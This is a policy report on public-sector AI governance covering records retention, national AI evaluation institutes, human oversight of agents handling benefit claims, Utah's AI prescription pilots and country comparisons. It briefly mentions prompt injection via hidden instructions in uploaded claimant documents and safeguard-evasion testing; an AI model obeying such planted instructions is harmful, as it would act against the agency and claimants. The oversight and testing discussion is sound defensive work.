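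The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) requires those who run AI systems to retain all user interactions as official records, including prompts and AI-generated content, so individual staff do not decide what to keep. This prevents the caseworker's problem, but most of the stored material will be trivial, and some will contain sensitive personal information that the agency must then protect for years.

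A benefit agency could reasonably choose something between the two. Its software could automatically save any AI material connected with a named person's claim, along with the model version, and keep both until the time for appeals and court cases had passed. Staff could delete other material, such as a reworded email about a meeting, much sooner.

The National Archives guidance would not prevent this, because it interprets only the Federal Records Act and sets no policy on privacy, AI governance or the disclosure of electronic evidence in litigation. Even where the Act allows an agency to discard a prompt, the agency may need it to defend a refusal in court, and the claimant may need it to show that the refusal was wrong.

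## What national AI research centres do

The public can learn from a register that an agency uses a scoring model and that a caseworker reviews the result. Finding out whether caseworkers notice the model's mistakes takes research, which few agencies have the staff or money to do. National research centres could do this research, although governments set up most of them for other purposes.

The centres produce four kinds of work: evaluations of advanced models, research on people working with AI, tools for public services, and fundamental research. Britain has an example of each:

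| | AI Security Institute | CHART | Incubator for Artificial Intelligence | SOFAIR and BOLD labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main output** | Evaluations of advanced models | Research on people working with AI | Tools for public services | Fundamental research |
| **Founder** | UK government, 2023 | GCHQ and three universities, 2026 | UK government, 2023 | UK Research and Innovation, 2026 |
| **Funding** | About £66 million a year | GCHQ is the government partner | Departmental budget | Up to £60 million between them |
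| **Staff** | Civil servants, many with technical backgrounds | University researchers | Civil servants, mainly engineers and designers | Academics and doctoral students |
| **Legal basis** | Part of a government department | Partnership with an agency that has its own statute | Part of a government department | Universities holding public grants |
| **Publication** | Selected results and open-source test software | Academic papers, probably alongside classified work | Code and some evaluations | Academic papers and open-source tools |

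None of the four can order a benefit agency to change a system or stop using it.

### Testing the most advanced models

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers created it without a statute, so it has relied on developers voluntarily giving it access to their models, sometimes before release. Its researchers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and how easily users can get around its safeguards. They share detailed findings with the developer and publish some of them. They have also released their testing software, Inspect, which an agency could use to run its own tests.

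These evaluations help the disability benefit agency only indirectly. If the language model that summarises its medical files passes every test for dangerous capabilities, the agency still doesn't know whether the model leaves out consultants' letters, and knows even less about whether a caseworker would notice the omission. Tests of safeguards are more useful, because a claimant could upload a document containing hidden instructions to the model. If the agency knows how often such attacks succeed, it can decide whether to let the model read uploaded documents.

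### The American centre

The US counterpart, which also began as an AI Safety Institute, sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), promising that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". FedScoop found that its main role was more or less unchanged, as it would still evaluate models' capabilities and weaknesses and act as industry's main contact in government. It also stayed within NIST (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

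An executive order of 2 June 2026 affected its position more than the renaming had. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* set up a new process for assessing models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency develop a classified way to measure these abilities.
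2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

NIST's director is only consulted. The order also says that it does not authorise any compulsory licence for new models.

Some secrecy is reasonable because a public ranking of models by hacking ability would help attackers choose one. But the secrecy seems to have spread beyond the test results. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed another outlet's report that officials had told a Commerce Department evaluation body to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. Later events are consistent with this second-hand account. The White House finalised the voluntary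 testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House then declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

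Another executive order, signed on 29 September, replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that "Super Intelligence" became the government's preferred term in official documents and communications. The visible effect on the centre was a new abbreviation, CAISSI, which NIST was using by November.

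The change has been uneven. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017), which long predates the order, had its new title by the day after the signing but still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. The State Department applied the new term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). Anyone searching federal records for an agency's use of AI now needs to search for both terms.

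The centre still publishes guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft document until 22 February. "Uplift" usually means how much more people can do with an AI system than without it. Evaluators mostly worry about uplift for attackers, but measuring it requires the same kind of comparison as testing caseworkers with and without a model. A sound method for one could be adapted to the other with little effort.

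NIST also has a separate testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which it launched in July. The programme will supply exclusive data for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Fresh data makes it less likely that a developer has already trained its model on the test.

### Counterparts and the international network

Other governments have set up similar institutes, with quite different hosts:

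| Country | Host | Start | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body | February 2024 | Brings together several ministries and publishes guides to testing |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | May 2024 | Has led joint tests in several languages |
| South Korea | State electronics and telecoms research institute | November 2024 | Has a legal basis in the country's AI Basic Act |
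| Canada | Federal innovation department | November 2024 | Began with C$50 million over five years, part of it for outside researchers |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | Announced January 2025 | A network of institutions instead of a single laboratory |
| Australia | Federal industry department | Announced November 2025 | Gives technical advice to regulators and agencies |

Australia's model comes closest to what a benefit agency needs, because the institute's job includes advising public bodies. Korea's has the strongest legal basis, although a statute that protects an institute's existence may not protect its budget.

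In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of these institutes. India was not among the founders. The members later replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement" and "evaluation". They share methods and run joint tests, partly to check whether two institutes get the same result from the same model.

In an early exercise, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, several languages and "closed-domain hallucination", in which a model adds claims that are not in the text it was given. Small differences in how they ran the tests affected the scores. The disability agency fears this kind of hallucination when a model summarises a medical file, so it should be wary of a supplier that quotes a single error rate without describing the test.

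### CHART: studying the people as well as the model

In November 2026, GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, announced the Centre for Human-AI Research and Technology (CHART) with the University of Manchester, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Salford. Its researchers will study how people and AI can work together, with national security and the future of work in mind, according to the University of Manchester's *GCHQ and Greater Manchester universities launch major new human-AI research centre*.

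N8 Research's *The North West Partnership for Security and Trust* describes an existing collaboration between GCHQ, the same three universities and Lancaster University. The partnership's researchers have worked on the energy use of machine learning, weaknesses in AI technologies and how computing may change over the next 15 years. Most of that work concerns the technology itself, whereas CHART gives more attention to the person using it.

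Intelligence analysts and disability caseworkers both have more material than they can read, may rely on software to sort or summarise it, and make decisions that can seriously affect someone who isn't in the room. But a refused claimant can appeal, which gives the agency some evidence of its mistakes. People whom an intelligence agency wrongly investigates may never find out, so analysts get less feedback.

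CHART has five priorities, and each needs a different kind of measurement.

How much staff should trust a system depends on how often it is right, so a survey of their trust alone can't show whether that trust is warranted. Suppose a system gets 90 files in 100 right, and two teams each accept 90 of its outputs. One team accepts all 90 correct outputs and rejects the 10 wrong ones. The other accepts 81 correct outputs and nine wrong ones. Both teams have the same override rate, although the second catches only one of the 10 errors. A useful study would therefore include cases with known answers and record acceptance separately for correct and incorrect outputs. It should also track whether people keep using the system after they see it fail, since they may stop using it even for tasks it does well.

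**Understandable outputs.** To test whether an explanation helps caseworkers understand an output, researchers could ask them to predict how the output would change if a fact in the file changed, for instance if the claimant had seen a specialist twice. They could also plant errors and count how many the caseworkers find. These tests are more informative than asking caseworkers whether they like the explanation, because people often say they like explanations that have taught them nothing. The comparison group should get the same amount of time but no explanation, because an explanation may help only by making people spend longer on the file.

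Two colleagues who divide a task need a shared understanding of what each has done and what remains. A caseworker may assume that an AI system has checked every document when it could read only the typed ones. To measure how well she understands the system's progress, researchers could stop the work halfway, ask her what the system has covered and what it will do next, and compare her answers with the log. Aviation researchers similarly freeze a flight simulator and question the pilots. Researchers should also check for the opposite failure, in which the system lacks a fact that everyone in the office takes for granted, such as which claims are urgent.

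**Human control and accountability.** Researchers can measure human control by introducing a fault and recording how long staff take to notice it, how long they take to stop the system, and how many decisions go out in the meantime. To test accountability, they could give the records to two investigators who were not there and ask each of them who decided what, and on what information. If the investigators name different people, the records are not good enough. In intelligence work, the investigators should also be able to tell whether an official considered if an intrusion was necessary and proportionate, or simply took the next name on a ranked list.

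**Loss of skills** is the slowest of the five to study, because it may happen over years. Researchers would need to test staff working without the AI, both before it is introduced and at intervals afterwards, and compare them with colleagues who never used it. There is some early evidence from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28% of unaided colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so another change at the time may explain the drop. New recruits have no earlier skill to lose, so a study would have to test whether they ever learn to do the job without AI.

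The priorities can also conflict. Explanations have sometimes increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, so a team that only made outputs seem easier to understand could make decisions worse. Each study should therefore also count the errors that remain in the final decisions.

The three universities advertised a similar programme in August 2026. The University of Manchester's *Research Fellowship in Human AI-Teaming* (2026) offers up to three fellowships with UK government support. The advertisement does not mention CHART, but its terms are probably the best guide to how CHART's researchers will work. Fellows need expertise in behavioural science, AI or both, and must be willing to undergo security vetting. They will have mentors in both the university and the government. The fellowships initially run until March 2028, which is enough time for good experiments on trust and explanations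 but probably not for convincing work on the loss of skills.

### Building tools and changing the technology

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which developed Caddy, builds software for public services. The government founded it in November 2023 and planned a few months later to expand it from about 30 people to 70. It cannot make departments adopt its tools, so it has to build something they want. This gives it a practical advantage over a university. If caseworkers keep missing the link from a summary to the original document, the team can move the link and see within weeks whether they use it.

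But the Incubator also has an interest in good results, because people will judge it partly by how many departments use its tools. It publishes code and some evaluations, which lets outsiders check part of its work. A team that did not build a high-stakes tool should test whether reviewers catch the tool's errors.

The two university labs work on a much longer timescale. UKRI, the main public funder of research in Britain, will give them up to £60 million through its engineering and physical sciences council. University College London leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research (SOFAIR) Lab, which aims to develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware. The University of Oxford leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery (BOLD) Lab, which is looking for new ways for AI to learn and has a research strand on human-centred AI. Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive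 £60m AI funding boost*, presents the approach as a response to Britain's inability to outspend the big technology companies.

UKRI had planned to spend £40 million on one lab. It funded two instead, giving each about £8 million to start with and making the rest of the money depend on an assessment in autumn 2026. At least ten doctoral students at each lab will share £2 million of the money.

If the two labs succeed, they could give the disability agency better choices when it buys a system, though neither will tell it how long a caseworker needs for a file. An agency that runs an open-source model on its own computers can keep the version it tested for as long as it likes, and no supplier can replace the model without notice. The agency would need engineers to maintain it, which many agencies do not have.

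### From findings to deployment standards

Research changes how agencies use AI when someone turns it into a rule, a contract term or at least official guidance. No country in the table does this automatically, but two British cases show how it can happen.

In 2019 the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, convened citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. The juries mostly put accuracy ahead of an explanation when AI was used to diagnose a stroke, but cared more about having the decision explained in recruitment and criminal justice. The following year, the ICO and the institute published guidance that tells organisations to fit their explanations to the setting. The findings reached the guidance quickly because the ICO had helped to commission the research and knew how it would use the results. The guidance is not binding, and the juries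 could show only what people wanted from an explanation, not whether it helped them find a mistake.

In the other case, the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, worked with partner agencies abroad to publish guidelines in 2023 on building secure AI systems. The British government used them as the basis for a voluntary code of practice in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification that year, less than two years after the guidelines were published. Under the code, developers should build in the means for human oversight and make outputs easy for the responsible person to assess. But the guidelines drew mainly on expert judgement about security, and nobody had to show that a reviewer could assess the outputs in practice.

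NIST is well placed to turn evaluation results into guidance quickly, since it both evaluates models and writes technical guidance, although the guidance is generally voluntary.

Evidence about reviewers has had less influence. Green proposed in 2021 that agencies test human oversight before launch, but neither the US minimum practices nor Canada's directive requires an agency to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. One reason may be that there is no agreed test. CHART could publish a standard method, with sample cases, planted errors and a way to report the results. A central office could then require agencies to use it for high-risk systems, much as M-25-22 already requires them to secure testing rights from suppliers.

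### Independence from the sponsor

Researchers outside government struggle to study real decisions because they need confidential files, time with busy officials and permission from managers. The Allegheny County study was possible only because researchers could use the county's records. Without such access, researchers tend to recruit students or members of the public. A sponsor inside government can give them access to experienced analysts, real tools and the working conditions in which people become tired or bored.

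In return, the sponsor gets some control. Successful applicants for the Manchester fellowships must revise their proposals in consultation with government colleagues, so that the research addresses government priorities. Fellows will be expected to seek publication in academic journals, "subject to approval from the government sponsor", and some of their work may be classified. The University of Manchester is open about these terms, so researchers know what they are accepting. The public is less able to find out about the work. Universities must answer freedom of information requests, but the law exempts information that comes from GCHQ or relates to it.

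Even a sponsor acting in good faith could mislead the public. Suppose researchers test ten systems that analysts use and find that the analysts catch most errors in four and miss most in six. The six bad results describe weaknesses that a hostile state could exploit, so the sponsor has a sound security reason to withhold them and publish only the four good ones. Other agencies would then read four studies in which human review worked well and conclude that it usually does.

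Several measures would reduce this problem without exposing secrets. CHART could publicly list each study when it begins, with its question and planned measurements, so readers would know how many results were missing. The sponsor could limit its objections to security details and raise them within a fixed time. Researchers could also repeat a classified experiment on ordinary civilian work. For example, if analysts miss more errors when a summary hides its sources, a benefit agency could probably test for the same effect on old disability claims and publish everything except the claimants' details.

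The choice of questions is harder to correct, because studies that nobody commissions leave no record. A sponsor that has already bought a system is more likely to fund research on how staff can use it better than on whether they would do better without it. University researchers with other funding can study the second question, which is a reason to keep funding them. The law governing UKRI recognises the principle that expert review is the best basis for choosing individual research proposals. Researchers with UKRI grants are therefore freer to choose their questions than those who need a sponsor's approval, but they have less access to working officials.

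In the United States, the argument is about who checks the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the June order lets the director of the NSA both set the threshold for a covered model and decide which models meet it, so nobody outside could catch a technical error. The paper proposes that federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and AI developers do not pay for their work. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for the trusted partners that get early access to covered models.

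This would be an improvement, especially for finding mistakes in the tests. But the centres it names work under contracts with the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of the AI companies than of the government. The public would also learn nothing from a second classified assessment unless someone published at least its method and general conclusions.

### When a new government changes the remit

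A centre without its own statute can change direction quickly. Britain's AI Safety Institute was founded by the Conservative government. Seven months after Labour took office in July 2024, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyber attacks and crime rather than on bias or freedom of speech. A government may reasonably give a small institute a narrower job, but bias is one of the main risks when an agency scores disability claims, and no other body with the same money and technical staff automatically took over that work.

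The American renaming four months later looked more dramatic but initially changed less. The secretary attacked earlier "censorship and regulations" in a statement, but the centre kept its host and most of its tasks. The bigger change came a year later, under the same president, when the June order gave security agencies the leading role in classified cyber assessments. A change of name is therefore a poor guide to how a centre's work has changed. Better indicators are who selects the models for testing and who can read the results.

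Legal independence does not fully protect a centre from political pressure if it depends on public money. The Alan Turing Institute is a charity with its own trustees. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, wrote to its chair, asking the institute to prioritise defence and national security and indicating that its government funding could be reviewed. The chief executive announced her departure that September, after months of internal dispute. The institute had previously helped to write guidance on explaining AI decisions and on ethics in the public sector. Long-term research on how officials use AI is difficult to sustain if a minister can redirect the organisation doing it.

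Decisions in one country can also affect a centre in another. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's institute relies on developers to give it access voluntarily, and many of the most capable models are American. If American companies could no longer share models before release, the institute would have to start testing them at about the same time as everyone else, including the agencies that wanted its advice.

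## Overseeing AI agents that work faster than staff can check

Most reviewers described so far check one output per case, such as a score, a summary or a draft refusal, but an AI agent may take many actions on each case. At the disability benefit agency, an agent could read a new claim, ask a hospital for a missing record, send the claimant a reminder, book a medical assessment and update the file. An agent that handled 500 claims a day and took 20 actions on each would take 10,000 actions a day.

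### The cost of approving every action

If each check takes three minutes, checking 10,000 actions takes 500 hours. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on checks can complete 120, so the agency would need 84 reviewers. It would also spend an hour of staff time on every claim, possibly more than caseworkers needed before they had an agent. Cutting each check to 40 seconds would reduce the number of reviewers to 19, but they would have little chance of noticing a mistake.

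Checking actions one at a time can also miss errors that build up over several steps. Suppose the agent requests a record from a hospital, gets no reply, sends one reminder and then closes the claim as incomplete. Each step follows the procedure, and a different reviewer might reasonably approve each one. Someone who read the whole claim would see that nobody had telephoned the hospital, and that the claimant was about to lose her benefit because the hospital had not replied.

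### Two American officials on human review

At a technology conference in Washington in October 2026, two US officials separately took opposite positions on this problem. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said his agency no longer had the resources or contract support to keep a human in the loop. He wanted agents to do the work "and then report back to us". He would give them "minimal privileges, minimal role", monitor networks and tools continuously, and let agents run unattended only in an agency with good risk management and well-protected networks.

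Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop. He said AI poses a real threat to security and compared the situation to giving a child a gun, where the adult remains responsible for the consequences.

Rojas is right that a rule doesn't protect anyone if agencies lack the staff to follow it. But his substitute suits IT security better than benefit decisions. Monitoring software can raise an alarm when an agent opens a database it has no reason to use, but an agent that wrongly closes a claim uses only the access it is supposed to have, so nothing looks unusual. A shortage of reviewers is also as good a reason to give agents less work as to check them less, which Rojas partly concedes with his "minimal role". Phogat is right about responsibility, but an official responsible for 10,000 actions still doesn't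 have time to read them all.

### What a random sample can find

An agency that cannot check everything can check a random sample. If a share *p* of actions fail, the chance that *n* random checks include no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1% and 299 checks, that chance is just under 5%, so the agency has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The checks take about 15 hours, so they need three reviewers instead of 84. The same 299 checks would be enough for a million actions, because the calculation depends on the failure rate and hardly at all on the total number of actions.

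Rare errors are much harder to find this way:

| Share of actions that fail | Failures among 10,000 actions | Chance that 299 checks include one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 3% | 29,956 |

Suppose that once a day the agent stops the payments of someone with no other income. At 299 checks a day, the agency would need about 100 days to reach a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case, and by then about 100 people would have lost their only income.

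The calculation also depends on reviewers recognising every failure they see. If they notice only half, the agency needs 598 checks to detect a 1% failure rate. Sampling mostly reveals errors rather than correcting them. On a day with 100 failures, 299 checks would include about three, and the other 97 would remain uncorrected unless staff traced the cause and searched for similar cases.

The agency can do better by checking a larger share of the riskier actions. It could check every stopped payment, one in ten letters to hospitals and a handful of address changes. It should also sample whole claims, so that reviewers can see both that the hospital did not reply and that the file was closed. Setting these rates depends on knowing in advance which actions could do serious harm, and an agent with broad access may take harmful actions that nobody listed.

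### Saving approval for the steps that matter

In January 2026 Singapore published guidance for organisations that use AI agents. Its digital ministry, MDDI, called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that humans are "ultimately accountable". Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

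The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a public body, wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and updated it in May and June. In it, IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent's work "becomes impractical at scale". It asks organisations to set checkpoints where an agent must wait for a person. These should cover high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as deleting data or making payments, and unusual behaviour. If no supervisor is available, the system should refuse the action by default.

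Checkpoints can multiply quickly because the list of irreversible actions includes sending communications. If three of the 20 actions on each disability claim are letters or messages, the agency has 1,500 a day to approve and needs 13 reviewers. It could reasonably let the agent send standard reminders and require approval only for letters that refuse a claim, stop a payment or set a deadline. The agency would still need a check on the address for each reminder, because one sent to the wrong address could reveal someone's illness.

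Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the number of checkpoints staff need. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires, and having the system block forbidden actions instead of relying on instructions to the agent. An agent that can read payment records but not change them cannot stop a payment by mistake, but it can still misread a record and recommend that a caseworker stop the payment.

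One of IMDA's case studies comes from Dayos, a software company that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos graded each type of request by how much harm an error could do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests by itself, including password resets, and a reviewer audits some of them afterwards. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Government risk tiers are usually based on harm and reversibility, not on whether review is feasible. Dayos leaves an action to people when it is dangerous and nobody can review it properly.

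An agency can combine several substitutes for approving everything, and each has a different weakness:

| Substitute | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Puts some actions out of the agent's reach | Errors in the work it may do |
| Approval of irreversible or rights-affecting steps | Lets a person stop a serious error in time | Harm from steps that staff classed as minor |
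| Random sampling | Reveals common errors cheaply | Rare errors, and most of the common ones outside the sample |
| Staged release | Limits how many people an early fault affects | Faults that appear only after staff relax the checks |
| Power to halt | Stops a known fault from spreading | Harm done before anyone notices |

For benefits, human approval of rights-affecting steps should come first, because it is the only one of the five measures that lets a person stop a wrongful refusal before it affects an individual claimant.

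### Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions

The US state of Utah has published unusually precise rules for reducing human review over time. They apply to a pilot that Nolla Health, a start-up, began on 5 October 2026, in which its AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state relaxes certain rules for 12 months but does not endorse the product, and the company is fully responsible for operating and monitoring it.

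Patients complete a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The AI may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, for adults with mild to moderate acne, and it must block or refer patients who are pregnant, among others. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out the company's plan for review:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
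|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a person | None given |

To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the system must not have missed any case its rules should have blocked. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the pilot goes back to full review by physicians. This return to full review is the best feature of the design, because an agency that has cut its reviewers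 tends to find it hard to bring them back.

The numbers are less reassuring for rare harms. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such reaction among 500 patients. The agreement target also permits five disputed prescriptions in the first 100. At the same rate, 25 of the next 500 patients would receive a prescription before a physician disagreed with it. That may be tolerable for a skin cream that a patient can stop using, but it would be a poor rule for benefit refusals, where 25 people might miss their rent.

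Agreement may also make the AI look better than it is, because the two physicians know what it recommended when they judge it. As with caseworkers, the test would be better if some physicians chose a treatment before seeing the AI's recommendation.

Every prescription goes out under the name and licence of a supervising physician, including third-stage prescriptions that nobody reads. The physician could become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a process the company designed. Utah reduces this risk by forbidding the company to disclaim liability for medical harm in its terms and requiring it to insure itself or hold malpractice cover.

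Utah's medical licensing board has questioned the supervision of an earlier pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter in April, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Doctors were still reviewing the renewals seven months after the pilot began, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) calls the wider programme controversial and reports that three new pilots could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review.

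The state originally let Doctronic's whole pilot advance after 250 prescriptions. It now requires 250 for each group of medicines, so good results on one group no longer loosen review of another. The disability agency could do the same by counting claims with thin medical records separately. If most claimants have full records, an agent could reach 95% agreement overall while getting many of those with thin records wrong.

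Delay also has drawbacks. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI policy office, said the state has too few health workers, long waits and high prices. Four weeks of full review followed by eight of retrospective review is a modest burden for finding the common faults.

### Halting agents, and what governments promise

In June 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published an *Agentic AI addendum* to the country's AI technical standard, presenting it as a way to use more autonomous systems "while maintaining human oversight and control" (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026). Under the addendum, agencies must assign responsibility for each agent and name who is accountable for the resulting decisions. They must also stay at the early design or experimental stage until they have confirmed that their data and security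 suit the agent's level of autonomy. Despite this firm wording, the Digital Transformation Agency describes the addendum as best-practice guidance that agencies are "expected to apply".

The addendum also calls for kill switches and a way to restore the last safe state. An agency can restore a database if it has kept copies, but this does not reverse the effects of letters already sent. If an agent has sent 400 mistaken refusal letters, some of those claimants will already have borrowed money or given up. The agency therefore needs a list of everyone the agent dealt with since the fault began, and staff who can contact them. It also needs someone on duty with the authority to halt the agent, because a fault on Friday evening could affect thousands of claims by Monday.

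GovTech, which builds digital services for Singapore's government, has introduced its own agents in stages. In October 2025 it gave its employees two coding assistants for use on lower-risk systems, without connections to outside tools. IMDA reports that GovTech began extending them to developers in other agencies in 2026, with contractors to follow. GovTech also let developers run some commands in an isolated environment without constant approval, which reduced the strain on the people approving them. Coding is easier to start with than benefits because a developer can test a program before the public depends on it.

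Some governments want agents to deal with the public directly. Abu Dhabi's digital strategy for 2025–2027 aims to automate all government processes. In January 2026 the British government chose the AI company Anthropic to help build an agent-based assistant for GOV.UK, starting with support for jobseekers. The government plans to introduce it in phases and to let users opt out and control what it remembers about them. These measures protect jobseekers' privacy and their choice to use the service, but they also need an official who can reverse the assistant's mistakes, such as submitting the wrong form. Under IMDA's framework, organisations should tell users what an agent is authorised to do and give them a human contact for when it goes wrong. A public service should offer at least that much.

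## The same system under different countries' rules

The disability benefit agency uses one model to score claims and a language model to draft decisions, which a caseworker signs. Suppose an ordinary civilian department launches this system in December 2026 in one of five countries. Germany represents the EU here because member states write their own rules on benefit procedure. The claimant is again the woman whose illness comes and goes, and the language model drafts a refusal.

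| | Canada | United States | Germany | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Do the rules apply?** | Yes, because the system supports a decision | Yes, unless the agency rebuts the high-impact presumption | Data protection and social law apply now, the AI Act's high-risk duties from December 2027 | Yes, but the safeguards for automated decisions apply only if the caseworker adds little | Yes, through the national AI policy |
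| **What must happen before launch?** | Impact assessment, bias testing, legal advice and usually outside expert review | Testing, impact assessment and internal independent review | Data protection impact assessment | Data protection impact assessment and attention to equality | AI impact assessment and a named owner |
| **Must a person make the final decision?** | At levels III and IV | No general rule | If the case needs an official's attention | No general rule | No general rule |
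| **What does the agency publish?** | Impact assessment, expert findings and a register entry | An inventory entry and any waiver | Little yet; later an EU database entry | A transparency record | A statement about the whole agency |
| **How can she challenge the refusal?** | Reconsideration, then a tribunal | Agency appeals, then a court | Written objection, then a social court | Reconsideration, then a tribunal | Internal review, then a tribunal |
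| **What if the agency ignores the rules?** | Treasury Board measures; a court may overturn the decision | It must stop using the system | A court may overturn the decision; the data protection regulator can order changes | The regulator can order changes or impose a fine; a court may overturn the decision | The policy sets no fixed penalty; a tribunal may overturn the decision |

### Whether a person must decide

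The countries differ most if the agency wants to drop the caseworker's signature. In Canada, whether it may do so depends on the system's impact score. Under German social law, it depends on the individual claim, and an authority may issue a benefit decision entirely by machine only if nothing about the case calls for an official. The authority must also consider relevant facts that the claimant supplies and the automatic procedure would miss. If a claimant writes on the form that her illness fluctuates, an official should deal with her claim. This protects her better than a score for the whole system, provided that the software flags what she wrote as a reason to involve an official.

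British and Australian law already allows computers to decide benefit claims. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, notes that section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 permits departments to use them this way. Services Australia's *Social Security Guide* cites a similar provision, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, which lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions. Decisions made under these provisions still need a sound basis in law and evidence. The Robodebt debts were unlawful even though section 6A was in force throughout the scheme.

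Because the claim involves health data, the British department also has to satisfy the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Without the claimant's explicit consent, it can leave the decision to the software only if the law requires or authorises this and there is a substantial public interest. The department can reasonably argue that the 1998 Act authorises this. It would then have to tell the claimant about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asked.

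A British claimant could therefore have a person look at her case after the refusal, if she knew to ask, while a Canadian claimant at level III would have this before the refusal, without having to ask. The difference matters most to people who are too ill or too discouraged to complain.

Administrative law also limits the British department. Counsel warns that without human oversight, a system may unlawfully fetter discretion, which happens when an official who has a choice acts as if a fixed rule left none. The new data protection rules are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, so the older, stricter test governs a refusal from January 2026.

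In the United States, OMB's memo leaves the question open, so whether an official has to decide depends on the benefit statute.

### What the claimant finds out

All five countries let people appeal against benefit refusals, and most of these appeal routes are older than the AI. The countries differ in how much the claimant knows about the model when she appeals. Canada tells claimants the most. From level II upwards, the department must announce in plain language that an automated system will help make the decision, and must explain any refusal, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat.

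In Britain, the department has to tell her about the automation only if the caseworker's involvement was not meaningful. She would therefore need to know how the caseworker worked to find out whether the department should have told her. The department may still owe her some information under the wider rules that LOTI describes. In Germany, the authority must give reasons for its decision, and she will also be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply.

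### Exceptions, pilots and penalties

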